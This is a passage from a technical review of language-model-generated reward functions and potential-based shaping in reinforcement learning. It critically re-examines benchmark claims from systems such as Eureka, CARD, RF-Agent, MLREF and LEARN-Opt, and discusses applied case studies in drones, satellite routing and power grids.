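The second learner makes the same correction, because its table already contains γΦ(s′) and Φ(s). The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so two learners that choose actions by comparing Q-values also behave alike.

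Shaping is thus a first guess about the value of each state, which experience then corrects. A good guess reduces the exploration needed, but correcting a bad one takes time. Wiewiora warns that when the starting values are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, this time grows only polynomially.

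Even a perfect potential can fail to help. In a 2025 experiment, Müller and Kudenko set the potential of each square in a 25-by-25 grid to its true value under the best policy. An agent whose Q-values all started at 1 or −1 still had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the Q-values started at 0, the agent converged quickly but took many more steps to stabilize.

The same paper derives two practical limits. First, the potential just before the goal should be smaller than the goal reward. If the goal reward is 1 and the state before it has a potential of 2, the last step gets a reward of −1, and the agent at first learns to avoid the goal. Second, slow progress can get negative rewards. With γ = 0.99, a step from a state with potential 0.5 must raise the potential by more than about 0.005 to get a positive reward. An arm that acts 20 times a second and takes two seconds to go from 0.5 to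 0.7 falls just short of that, so it gets slightly negative rewards all the way.

These results come mostly from small problems whose value estimates are stored in a table. In a neural network, changing the estimate for one state also changes it for others, and the network can't easily be initialized to chosen values. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping converged only marginally faster there, but rescaling its terms did much less harm. This lower sensitivity to scaling could be useful when language models design rewards, because they are better at choosing terms than weights.

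### Potentials from language models

Several groups have asked language models for a potential instead of a reward. Hounwanou and colleagues have the model split a task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this score times a constant c. They argue that wrong scores can slow learning by any amount but can't change the best policy. They tested four potentials on a problem with three states, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and the best policy was the same each time.

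Their guarantee is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded potential and puts no condition on the final state. In their three-state problem, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the final state in two steps and loses 0.1 each time it stays put. If the final state had a potential of −10 and the others zero, with their γ of 0.9, finishing would return −7.2, less than the −1 for staying put forever. Scores between 0 and 1 rule out this case, but they can still give an agent too much reward for ending an episode in failure.

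A second gap appears when the subgoal changes. The shaping term scores both states of a step against the same subgoal, so neighbouring terms no longer cancel at the change. An agent that completes one subgoal (score 1) and moves to another (score 0) keeps a bonus of about c. This would encourage detours, because the plans contain many unnecessary subgoals. For 20 small grid tasks, the language model Qwen-2.5 wrote plans with an average of eight subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the correct plan. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would make the terms cancel again.

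Hounwanou and colleagues did not test the shaping in training. Shaping would have required about two model calls per step and taken weeks on their hardware, so they turned it off by setting c to zero. An agent that received only the current subgoal as extra input succeeded 9.3% of the time on a key-and-door task, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO. This difference is weak evidence because the experiment used three seeds and a sixteenth of the usual training time.

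An offline designer avoids those calls by writing the potential as code. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4o once, before training, for a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the current subtask from the state, and a function that measures overall progress. Progress is the potential, and the agent gets a separate bonus for success. On two of the harder tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill, the method succeeded almost every time, while the baselines' success rates stayed below 15%.

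A further experiment used the progress function directly as the reward. Success rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as you would expect if the agent had learned to stay in high-progress states. But as described, this version also dropped the success bonus, which may explain part of the decline.

Wiewiora's result does not guarantee faster convergence, although Zhang and colleagues present it that way. Shaping helps only if the potential is good, and the proof covers tables of Q-values, whereas their agents are neural networks trained with PPO and soft actor-critic.

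Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, build potentials from plans that a language model writes before training. The gain depended on the task and the plan:

- Shaping helped a lot where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, and not at all in an empty room, where there is little to plan.
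- Incomplete plans made of single movements did not help.
- Incomplete plans made of subgoals such as "pick up the key" did, even with only one subgoal.

For the subgoal plans, the potential Φ is the number of subgoals met, and the printed shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which omits γ. The omission adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct term. With two subgoals met and γ = 0.99, that is 0.02 per step, the same bonus that outweighed the goal above. The shaped agents still learned faster than the unshaped ones, so the omission did no visible harm, but a small slip like this is enough to lose the guarantee.

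Müller and Kudenko's 2026 experiments are the clearest test of the theory. During training, a small vision-language model picked the image closer to the goal from pairs of camera images, and a neural network learned a potential from these choices. The guarantee still holds when the potential is updated in this way, although it does not generally hold when rewards are switched. For comparison, the researchers learned a reward in much the same way and added it directly to the sparse reward. The potential sped up learning on all five main tasks. The direct reward did about as well on two but interfered with learning on the other three, where it could lead to a worse final policy.

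They then replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct answers a fixed share of the time, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate. When most answers were wrong, they started out worse than agents without shaping, but they learned the task even when every answer was wrong. This matches the theory, in which a potential affects how fast agents learn but not which policy is best.

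### Potentials for clinical data

*medR* borrows the form of potential-based shaping for intensive care but gives up the guarantee. A language model selects important measurements and writes a potential that is high when they are near healthy values. Old measurements count for less, and the whole potential shrinks as the stay goes on. The reward for each hour is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ·C(a)

where C(a) is the cost of treatment a and λ is its weight. There is no separate reward for survival, since frail patients can die despite good care, and so there is no underlying reward whose best policy the shaping could preserve.

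Over a whole stay, the potential terms telescope to γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so the total reward depends on the patient's condition at the end, the length of the stay and the penalty for treatment. Stabilising a patient early raises this total only if it shortens the stay, reduces treatment or improves the final state, although the shrinking potential is meant to reward early stabilisation. If the potential shrinks almost to zero by the end, the best policy is to treat as little as possible. The learning algorithms used in the study keep policies close to what clinicians did, which should limit such behaviour.

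The study estimated each policy's performance from past records, giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched what that policy would have chosen. The scores below use a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Hand-written, hour by hour | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
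| Code from GPT-5 in one pass | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Code from Qwen3-Max in one pass | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

medR comes first in every column, but its 95% interval overlaps with that of the runner-up each time. For dialysis the interval runs from −53 to −17.

Removing the potential lowered medR's own measures of reward quality, in one case from 0.82 to 0.24. Because medR uses these measures to choose among its candidate rewards, the drop does not show that the potential improves treatment or speeds up learning.

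### Do smoother rewards train more stably?

Cai and colleagues propose a test that needs no training at all. For each candidate reward, they estimate the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest change in reward between any two states:

L = max |R(s₁) − R(s₂)| / ‖s₁ − s₂‖

They choose the candidate with the smallest L because, they argue, a reward that changes less sharply with the agent's actions makes training more stable and convergence faster. The idea has some appeal because if tiny differences between states produce large jumps in reward, returns will be hard for a neural network to predict, and its errors will make policy updates noisy.

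However, the formula compares states, while the argument is about actions. A reward can change gradually from state to state and still jump when the action changes. The argument also requires a smooth environment. If a slight change in movement determines whether a robot drops an object, the return will change abruptly even if the reward is smooth.

A more basic problem is that L depends on the reward's scale. Dividing a reward by ten also divides L by ten but does not change the best policy. A reward that is zero everywhere has the lowest possible L, but the agent cannot learn anything from it.

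Choosing the reward with the smaller L can select a faulty one, as it would with the two cube rewards in the previous section. GPT-4's first version, which rewarded the arm for stopping two centimetres short, changes by less than 1 per metre of movement. The corrected version adds 5 when the cube's centre reaches 0.22 metres with the arm still. Two states 2 millimetres apart on either side of that line differ in reward by at least 5, so L is at least 2,500, and this bound grows without limit as the states get closer together.

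The estimate also depends on which states the test compares. Cai and colleagues have the language model generate the samples, and these samples may miss both the sharpest jumps and the states that the agent will visit.

Their experiment trains agents on a hand-written reward and on the selected one, which adds a term for the drone's position. It does not compare candidates with high and low L, so it can't show whether smoothness made the difference. A proper test would put several rewards on the same scale, train agents on each with several seeds, and check whether L predicts how fast and how steadily the task score rises.

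## Benchmark results reported by the authors of the methods

Most questions about generated rewards have no theoretical answer and must be tested by experiment, and the people who built the systems have run most of the experiments. They usually report results for the best reward found in a search, which can be far better than a reward generated in a single attempt.

### Eureka

In 2023, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a fast simulator that runs on graphics processors, and ranged from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, in which a pair of robot hands performs tasks such as passing an object from one hand to the other or turning a cup. Both benchmarks were released around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends, so that data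 probably contained little about them.

The paper's headline results are that Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of the tasks, and that the average normalised improvement was 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%.

The second figure rests on a normalised score:

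(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score and "human" is the result of training on the expert's reward. A method scores 0 if it does no better than the sparse reward and 1 if it equals the expert, so an improvement of 52% means an average of 1.52. On some tasks the human and sparse results are so close that the ratio becomes very large, as with one Eureka reward for opening a cabinet, which scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

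Their third baseline was L2R, an earlier system in which a language model fills in a template and sets the parameters of ready-made reward terms. Ma and colleagues built those terms from the expert rewards where they could, which gave L2R an advantage. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on harder ones. L2R tried 80 rewards per task and Eureka up to 400, but Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when it had also tried 80.

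The searches took a lot of computing. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so five searches for each of 29 tasks would take less than 145 days on that machine. The experts may also have drafted their rewards many times, but nobody counted the drafts.

Several further experiments show which parts of Eureka matter:

- Two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than 32 first drafts, on both benchmarks. Revision therefore adds something that extra sampling does not, at least at this small budget.
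- Without the report on each reward term, when the model saw only the task score, the normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. Ma and colleagues averaged over searches here instead of taking the best one, because the average says more about how the language model behaves.
- With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, scores fell but still matched or exceeded the experts' on most Isaac Gym tasks.
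- When the search started from the expert's reward, it beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. For lifting a kettle, a single revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%.

The kettle result led Ma and colleagues to suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

The Eureka paper also reports using the method to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then practised a fixed sequence of them, with the same reward throughout. It completed many spins in a row. A hand that skipped the first stage could not complete a single spin, so the result depended on the training schedule as well as the reward.

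The evidence on learning speed comes from learning curves averaged over the 20 two-handed tasks. Success rises faster with Eureka's rewards than with the experts', but less smoothly. Ma and colleagues suspect that the unevenness comes from the training settings, which the benchmark's designers had tuned for the expert rewards. Ma and colleagues did not retune the settings to test this.

The 95% confidence intervals cover 100 training runs, five for each two-handed task, and show that the advantage is not due to a few lucky seeds. But all five runs on a task used the same reward, so the intervals do not measure how good a reward another search would have found.

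On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the expert-written ones, and a few that trained better policies were negatively correlated. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover principles that run counter to human intuition. But a mistake in the formula is a simpler explanation for one of their examples, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. One term should reward fingertips for being near the object, but it gives a fingertip more than 10 centimetres away the full amount and a closer one less. A separate penalty has the opposite effect. The reward still reached a normalised score of 1.45, and a search that selects rewards by task score will keep one like this regardless of why it works.

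### Text2Reward and CARD

Text2Reward can produce a reward without any search, which makes its learning curves easier to interpret. Xie and colleagues plotted success rates during training for the generated and expert rewards on 17 manipulation tasks, with five seeds per task. On 13 of the 17, the generated reward was about as good as the expert's or better, in both final success and convergence speed. They tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones, so the comparison, if anything, favours the experts.

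The generated rewards did better than the expert's on four tasks. Agents were faster at learning to open a cabinet door and press a handle, and they succeeded more often at picking up a cube and opening a drawer. Two of these results are less impressive than they seem. Agents learned to open the cabinet door faster partly because the generated reward left out the last stage of the expert's, in which the robot steadies the door. The weights in the cube reward, as noted earlier, probably came from another expert's code.

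The shaded bands around the curves show the spread between seeds, not between generated rewards. The spread between rewards matters more to someone who plans to use the first reward the model writes.

Xie and colleagues also taught two simulated robots six movements, including a back flip, for which no expert reward existed. They watched 100 episodes of each movement and judged between 94% and 100% successful. They then transferred policies for picking up and stacking cubes from the simulator to a real Franka Panda arm, which used a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to locate the cubes. The transfer needed only minor calibration and some added noise. Their evidence is videos and still frames, which show that the transfer can work but not how often it does.

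CARD, which tests a revised reward on stored episodes before using it for training, tries at most three rewards per task. Sun and colleagues compared it with expert rewards, L2R, Text2Reward and Eureka on 12 manipulation tasks of the same kind, also plotting success rates over five seeds. CARD did about as well as the expert reward or better on ten tasks, including three where it did clearly better. It equalled or beat the other systems on every task, with its largest lead on Sweep Into.

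CARD used about 14,000 tokens of language-model input and output per task, while Eureka used about 663,000, or 47 times as many. Sun and colleagues measured each from only one run. Since CARD doesn't select the best reward function from a batch, its learning curves are closer than Eureka's to what a user would get.

The tradeoff is weaker protection from bad revisions. The test on stored episodes can reject a revised reward, but one that passes may still train a worse policy than the previous reward did. Sun and colleagues otherwise used two revisions, but when they allowed a third, performance improved on two hard tasks, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, and fell considerably on two others, Handle Press Side and Turn Faucet. They suspect that further edits by the model tend to make a good reward worse. A user who cannot compare the versions by task score would not know when to stop revising.

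### RF-Agent and MLREF: how one task can decide an average

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent, which searches a tree of reward functions, with Eureka and the automated version of REvolve. They allowed each method 80 reward functions per task on seven Isaac Gym tasks and 512 per task on ten two-handed tasks. They trained every final reward function with five seeds and report the standard deviation across seeds. With GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent's average normalised score on Isaac Gym was 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for REvolve.

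Roughly half of each of these averages comes from one task, in which a Franka arm has to open a cabinet. The expert reward scored 0.11 there and the sparse reward 0.04. RF-Agent scored 0.79, which becomes

(0.79 − 0.04) / (0.11 − 0.04) = 10.7

On the other six tasks, the ratio never exceeded 2.2. The denominator, 0.07, is no larger than the standard deviation of the expert reward's result. If the expert reward had scored one standard deviation higher, RF-Agent's ratio would have been 5.4 instead of 10.7.

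The ranking in a later study also depends on the cabinet task. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that keeps a pool of reusable reward terms instead of whole reward functions. They compared it with Eureka and RF-Agent on the same 17 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, five seeds per final reward and about 80 rewards per task for each system. They report a lead of 25.2% on the Isaac Gym tasks. The table shows the averages from both studies recalculated, first without the cabinet task and then with Ma and colleagues' limit of 3 on each task.

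| Experiment | System | As reported | Without the cabinet task | Limited to 3 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 | 1.58 |
| | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.83 |

In the RF-Agent study, excluding the cabinet task reduces RF-Agent's lead over Eureka from 34% to 12%. More of the lead remains with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, where RF-Agent scores 1.25 against Eureka's 0.83. In the MLREF study, the same exclusion moves Eureka from last place to first. MLREF is better at opening the cabinet, where it succeeded almost every time, but that result covers only one task.

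Liu and colleagues also took the expert-reward and sparse-reward scores from the RF-Agent study instead of training on those rewards again. Their results are therefore useful for comparing the three systems with one another, but are weak evidence of whether any of them outperforms the expert rewards.

On the two-handed tasks, MLREF's average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for Eureka and 65.1% for RF-Agent. Eureka had the highest score on five of the ten tasks, RF-Agent on three and MLREF on two. MLREF still had the highest average because it avoided some of the others' failures. In lifting a kettle, for example, MLREF's success rate was 90% and Eureka's was 44%, with a standard deviation of 38 points across Eureka's seeds.

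Liu and colleagues also call MLREF more stable, by which they mean that the best score in each round of the search falls less often, because the system returns to its earlier pool after a bad round. This helps the search but doesn't make training on the final reward any steadier. On the Shadow Hand task, where a robot hand turns an object, MLREF's final reward scored 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69 between seeds. Eureka's scored 17.11 with a standard deviation of 2.17.

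The MLREF study contains no learning curves for agents trained on the final rewards. Gao and colleagues plot such curves for the two-handed tasks, where agents trained on RF-Agent's rewards generally reached higher success rates for the same amount of experience.

In both studies, the choice of language model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of search method. In the RF-Agent experiments, Eureka averaged 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini, well below the experts, and 2.00 with GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues replaced MLREF's model with GPT-4o on three tasks, its average performance fell to 41% of the original. The success rate on one of these tasks, unscrewing a bottle cap, dropped from 99% to 4%. Removing any single part of the method lowered average performance less, to 73% without the pool, 64% without the automatic weighting and 53% without the step in which the model reflects on the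 task and the results.

### CoUR

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, reports the largest gains of all. Mo's system, CoUR, resembles URDP: it checks how far the language model's drafts of a reward term agree and tunes the weights by Bayesian optimisation. On the 29 tasks from the Eureka paper, its results were:

| Reward | Isaac Gym, normalised score | Two-handed tasks, success rate |
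|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Expert | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| L2R | 1.69 | 24.4% |
| Eureka | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| Text2Reward | 2.78 | 56.9% |
| CoUR | 5.62 | 65.6% |

The success rates are easier to trust than the normalised scores. Mo's average of 5.62 over nine tasks is hard to reach. With Gao and colleagues' baselines, a perfect result on the cabinet task would score 13.7, so the other eight tasks would have to average at least 4.6. The highest score on any other task in the RF-Agent and MLREF experiments is 2.5. Mo may have measured different baselines, but does not report scores for individual tasks, the spread between the five training runs or which language model was used.

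CoUR reports speed gains only over reduced versions of itself. Checking for agreement cut training iterations by 20%, and Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster than letting the language model set the numbers. Both figures seem to describe the search for a reward, not how fast an agent learns from the finished one.

The six studies so far all trained each final reward about five times, but they differ in what else they measured.

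| System | Rewards tried per task | Compared with | Learning speed | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Up to 400 | Expert, sparse, L2R | One average curve for 20 tasks | Yes, for 20 tasks together |
| Text2Reward | No search | Expert, L2R | Curve for each task | Yes |
| CARD | Up to 3 | Expert, L2R, Text2Reward, Eureka | Curve for each task | Yes |
| RF-Agent | 80 or 512 | Expert, sparse, Eureka, REvolve | Curves for two-handed tasks | Yes |
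| MLREF | 81 | Eureka, RF-Agent | No | Yes |
| CoUR | Not given | Expert, sparse, L2R, Eureka, Text2Reward | Only against itself | No |

The studies do not report how many steps training takes to reach a fixed success rate, so readers have to judge speed by eye from the learning curves, where there are any. None of the headline results shows how much the outcome varies from one complete search to the next.

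### LEARN-Opt: ten searches per task

LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, fills that last gap, but its main purpose is to work without a task score written by a person. The user supplies only a description of the robot and a sentence about the goal, such as "make the ant run forward as fast as possible".

In LEARN-Opt, a language model uses this text to list the robot's states and actions and write a batch of eight rewards. After a policy has been trained on each reward, the model works out what good behaviour would look like in the recorded data, proposes a measure of it, and writes code that calculates the measure and ranks the policies. LEARN-Opt generates three of these ranking programs independently and selects the best reward by a vote among them. The model then revises that reward, and later rounds reuse the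 same programs. An experiment on 150 sets of results supported using three programs with one measure each. More programs made little difference, and more measures per program made the choices worse.

The researchers ran ten searches with LEARN-Opt and ten with Eureka on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Eureka received a hand-written task score. Each search lasted five rounds of eight rewards, and all its training runs used the same seed. The researchers then trained agents with each search's final reward on that seed and four new ones. The table gives the results on the new seeds, where "average" is the mean of the ten searches and "best" is the best of the ten.

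| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
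| Cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

For both systems, the average result is worse than the default reward in every row, but the best of ten beats the default on four of the five tasks. In the paper's summary, the average candidate fails, where "candidate" means the winner of a complete search. Even after choosing from about 40 attempts, then, a user of either system would usually have done better to keep the default.

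Part of the trouble is in choosing rewards, not writing them. When the researchers gave LEARN-Opt the hand-written measures, its average speed on the ant task rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost equal to the default, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Results also improved on the quadcopter task, but they hardly changed on the cabinet task and got worse on the pole task. Eureka did badly on the cabinet task even with the right measure, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between the goal and the source code that Eureka reads.

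LEARN-Opt's rewards overfitted to the random seed used in the search. On the cabinet task, they averaged 0.36 on that seed and 0.15 on new ones. Eureka's rewards did not show this pattern and often did slightly better on new seeds.

Larger models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families also mostly gave averages below the default. All were modest models from 2025, and a current model might do better. The study did not measure how quickly agents learned.

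### What choosing the best reward does to a result

Suppose that one generated reward in five works. The typical reward then fails, but a batch of 16 contains at least one that works with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97

The table gives the same calculation for other success rates and for the budgets in the studies above.

| Share of rewards that work | 1 reward | 16 rewards | 80 rewards | 400 rewards |
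|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 55% | 98% |

With 400 attempts, a model that writes one good reward in a hundred looks almost as reliable as one that writes one in five. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is true of first drafts but not of revisions, and that the search can identify a good reward once it has one.

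Selecting the best of 16 generated rewards is fair when the user will run the same search. If simulation takes little compute and the task score is sound, it doesn't matter that the other 15 failed. The result then describes the whole system, including the compute it uses. It becomes misleading when readers take it as evidence about a single generated reward, or when each training run takes so much compute that they can do only two or three. For those readers, the averages in the LEARN-Opt table are a better guide.

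Using the same training runs to select a reward and to score it also inflates a method's reported results. For example, if 16 rewards all have a true success rate of 50%, one policy is trained on each, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best of the 16 will score about 68% on average by luck alone. New policies trained on that reward with different seeds would average 50%. Ma, Gao, Liu and their colleagues all train new policies on the selected reward, which removes most of this error.

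The LEARN-Opt comparison removes less of it, because the researchers chose the best of ten searches by its results on the same four new seeds that they then reported. A rough correction is possible. The average of four runs varies with half the standard deviation of a single run, and the best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On the cabinet task, the default reward scored 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Ten rewards exactly as good as the default would therefore produce a best score of about

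0.36 + 1.54 × 0.35 / 2 ≈ 0.63

LEARN-Opt's best result was 0.52, so its apparent win on this task could easily be luck. By the same test, LEARN-Opt beats the default on two tasks, the pole and the ant, instead of four. Eureka also keeps two wins, on the ant and, narrowly, on the quadcopter.

The Eureka and CoUR studies score each training run by the best of ten saved policies. The same rule applies to every reward, but it favours those that train erratically. If two rewards both average a 60% success rate, but the standard deviation across saved policies is 2 points for one and 10 for the other, their best-of-ten scores will be about 63% and 75%. Learning curves were less smooth under Eureka's rewards than under the experts' rewards, so some of Eureka's advantage over the experts may come from this rule.

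The relevant test also depends on whether the user needs a policy or a reward. Someone who needs one good policy can save the best one from the search and test it in new episodes, regardless of whether its reward would work again with another seed. Someone who needs the reward itself, to retrain after the robot changes or to use on a similar task, needs to know how it performs on seeds that weren't used to choose it.

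## Case studies in networks, power grids and racing

Engineers who work on drones, satellites and power grids have begun testing LLM-generated rewards in simulation. Their papers contain the most direct claims that such rewards give faster convergence and steadier policies than a heuristic reward. Most compare one generated reward with one hand-written reward, so the value of the comparison depends on what the language model added and what else differed.

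### A drone that collects sensor data

*Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a drone that gathers data from ten sensors in a 300-metre square and relays it to a base station. The drone flies at a fixed height and speed, and its radio signal also powers the sensors. The aim is to minimise energy use within limits on power, throughput, reliability and the age of the data.

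The hand-written reward came from earlier work and had the form

w × energy × penalty

GPT-4o's reward was

(w₁ × energy + w₂ × position) × penalty

The position term encourages the drone to stay near the centre of the sensors, which should shorten its flights and speed up transmission. GPT-4o checked its candidates for logic and the system checked their format, but the model got no feedback from training. The result is therefore close to a test of one-shot generation.

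The researchers trained agents for 200 episodes with two algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The generated reward lowered energy use with both, and with TD3 the final saving reached 7.2%. When they varied the size of the data packets, the largest saving was 6.2%. Their curves show energy use instead of return, so results under the two rewards can be compared. But the researchers don't report how many seeds they used or how many episodes the agents needed to reach a given energy level.

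The drone's position matters only through the energy it saves, so the position term adds no new objective to the heuristic. If the energy term measures total energy correctly, the best policy under the hand-written reward already uses the least energy, and no extra term can improve on it. In that case, unless the saving is due to chance, 200 episodes were too few to find that policy with the hand-written reward, and the position term brought the agent closer to it. Longer training might close the gap. The term could also do harm in another layout, since it rewards the drone for staying near the centre even if the sensors lie at the edges.

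The drone experiment in the wireless tutorial by Cai and colleagues also added a position term. The two papers share six authors, so the tutorial is not independent confirmation.

### Drones that answer questions about images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Onboard Vision-Language Inference*, simulated a drone that serves four users on the ground. Each user uploads a photo with a question, and a vision-language model on the drone answers it. A conventional solver sets the image resolution and transmission power, while an agent trained with PPO plans the flight. The aim is to shorten the longest wait among the users.

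The hand-written reward targets the backlog, meaning the data still to be uploaded, of the user who is furthest behind. In the researchers' system, LLaRA, GPT-4o writes several rewards and revises them after seeing the latency that each one produced. The final reward adds up three terms:

- minus the q-quantile of the backlogs, which is the smallest amount that at least a share q of the users do not exceed
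- the amount of data uploaded in this step, times a weight
- the distance by which the drone has approached the user who is furthest behind, times another weight

With four users, any q above 0.75 makes the quantile equal to the largest backlog, which the hand-written reward already targets. With a lower q, the term would leave out the user who is furthest behind.

The other two terms measure progress. The data uploaded in each step equals the drop in the total backlog. Over an episode, these drops add up to the starting backlog minus what is left, so every flight that completes the uploads earns the same undiscounted total from this term. The distance term adds up in the same way as long as the same user is furthest behind. Both terms resemble potential-based shaping, which can speed up learning without changing the goal. They only guide the agent toward the original objective, although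 Li and colleagues suggest that automated design may uncover latent ones.

LLaRA had 13.7% lower latency than PPO with the hand-written reward, and 11.7% lower latency in each of two tests with different user positions. Its latency was about 25% lower than that of a drone that flew to the centre of the users.

The researchers also report faster convergence and more stable training. Their evidence is a plot of latency during training, with a shaded band for the variance. They don't say how many runs it covers or how many episodes each method needed to reach a given latency. They also call the flight path smoother and more stable, but that describes the route, not the training.

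Part of the gain may come from picking the best of several candidate rewards. A sample prompt in the paper lists final latencies of 15.07, 12.36 and 14.34 seconds for three candidates, so the best was 18% below the worst. If this spread is typical, selection alone could produce an advantage of the reported size over a single hand-written reward.

### Routing data between satellites

*LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Each of the 140 satellites in a simulated constellation is an agent that decides which neighbour should receive a packet next. The baseline is the simulator's expert-written reward, which combines a distance term, a penalty for time spent in queues, and fixed bonuses or penalties for events such as delivery, a missing link or a loop. All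 agents learn with DDQN at the simulator's default settings.

LARGE first asks a language model for a reward without telling it which variables the simulator offers. A second call to the model writes the code and requests a new design if a variable is unavailable. LARGE then trains the agents for 0.2 seconds of simulated time, or about 35,000 training steps, and sends the results back to the model so it can revise the reward. The search ends when agents trained with the model's reward deliver more data per second than agents trained with the expert's. Separate searches with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached this point within three rounds.

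The researchers then trained new agents on the selected rewards for a full second and ran the finished policies for 12 seconds without further learning. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten seeds for these final runs. Path stretch is the number of hops a packet took divided by the smallest number possible.

| Reward | Data delivered (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Path stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
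| Expert | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 ± 2.4 | 1.464 ± 0.066 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 1.569 ± 0.088 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 ± 3.0 | 1.486 ± 0.034 |

Both generated rewards had beaten the expert's during the search but delivered less data on average in the final runs. For Opus's reward, the shortfall of 42 Mbps is smaller than its standard error of about 59, so it may be as good as the expert's. GPT-5.4's reward had a delay 2.6 standard errors above the expert's and a path stretch 3 standard errors above, and these differences are harder to attribute to chance.

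Based on the training curves alone, GPT-5.4's reward appeared to give the fastest convergence. Agents trained with it delivered the most data at most checkpoints during the one-second runs, although their packets took longer routes. In the final runs, they delivered the least data, and the spread between seeds was almost twice that of the expert's reward.

Casas and colleagues conclude that different language models offer different trade-offs between throughput, delay and route length. The training results fit this conclusion, but in the final runs Opus's reward did better than GPT-5.4's on all three measures. (The paper's discussion section swaps the two models' names, but its results table agrees with the rest of the text.) The final comparison also uses only one reward from each model, and a second search with GPT-5.4 might have found a better one.

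Among the rewards in these network studies, Opus's most clearly adds terms that the heuristic lacked. It ranks the available neighbours by data rate and by progress per unit of time, and compares the delay in a queue with the best available service time. It also penalises every hop and any packet that bounces back and forth. The expert's reward has no explicit term for data rate or hops, yet agents trained on it delivered slightly more data over slightly shorter routes. Its other terms evidently encouraged the same behaviour indirectly.

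### Penalties for a power grid

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RL2*, used the language model for a narrower task. In their simulated power networks, an agent sets the output of generators, solar panels and batteries every 15 minutes for a day. The researchers wrote the main reward themselves, as the negative of the operating cost. The model, qwen-max, wrote only the safety penalties, which apply when voltages stray more than 5% from their nominal value or power lines exceed their capacity.

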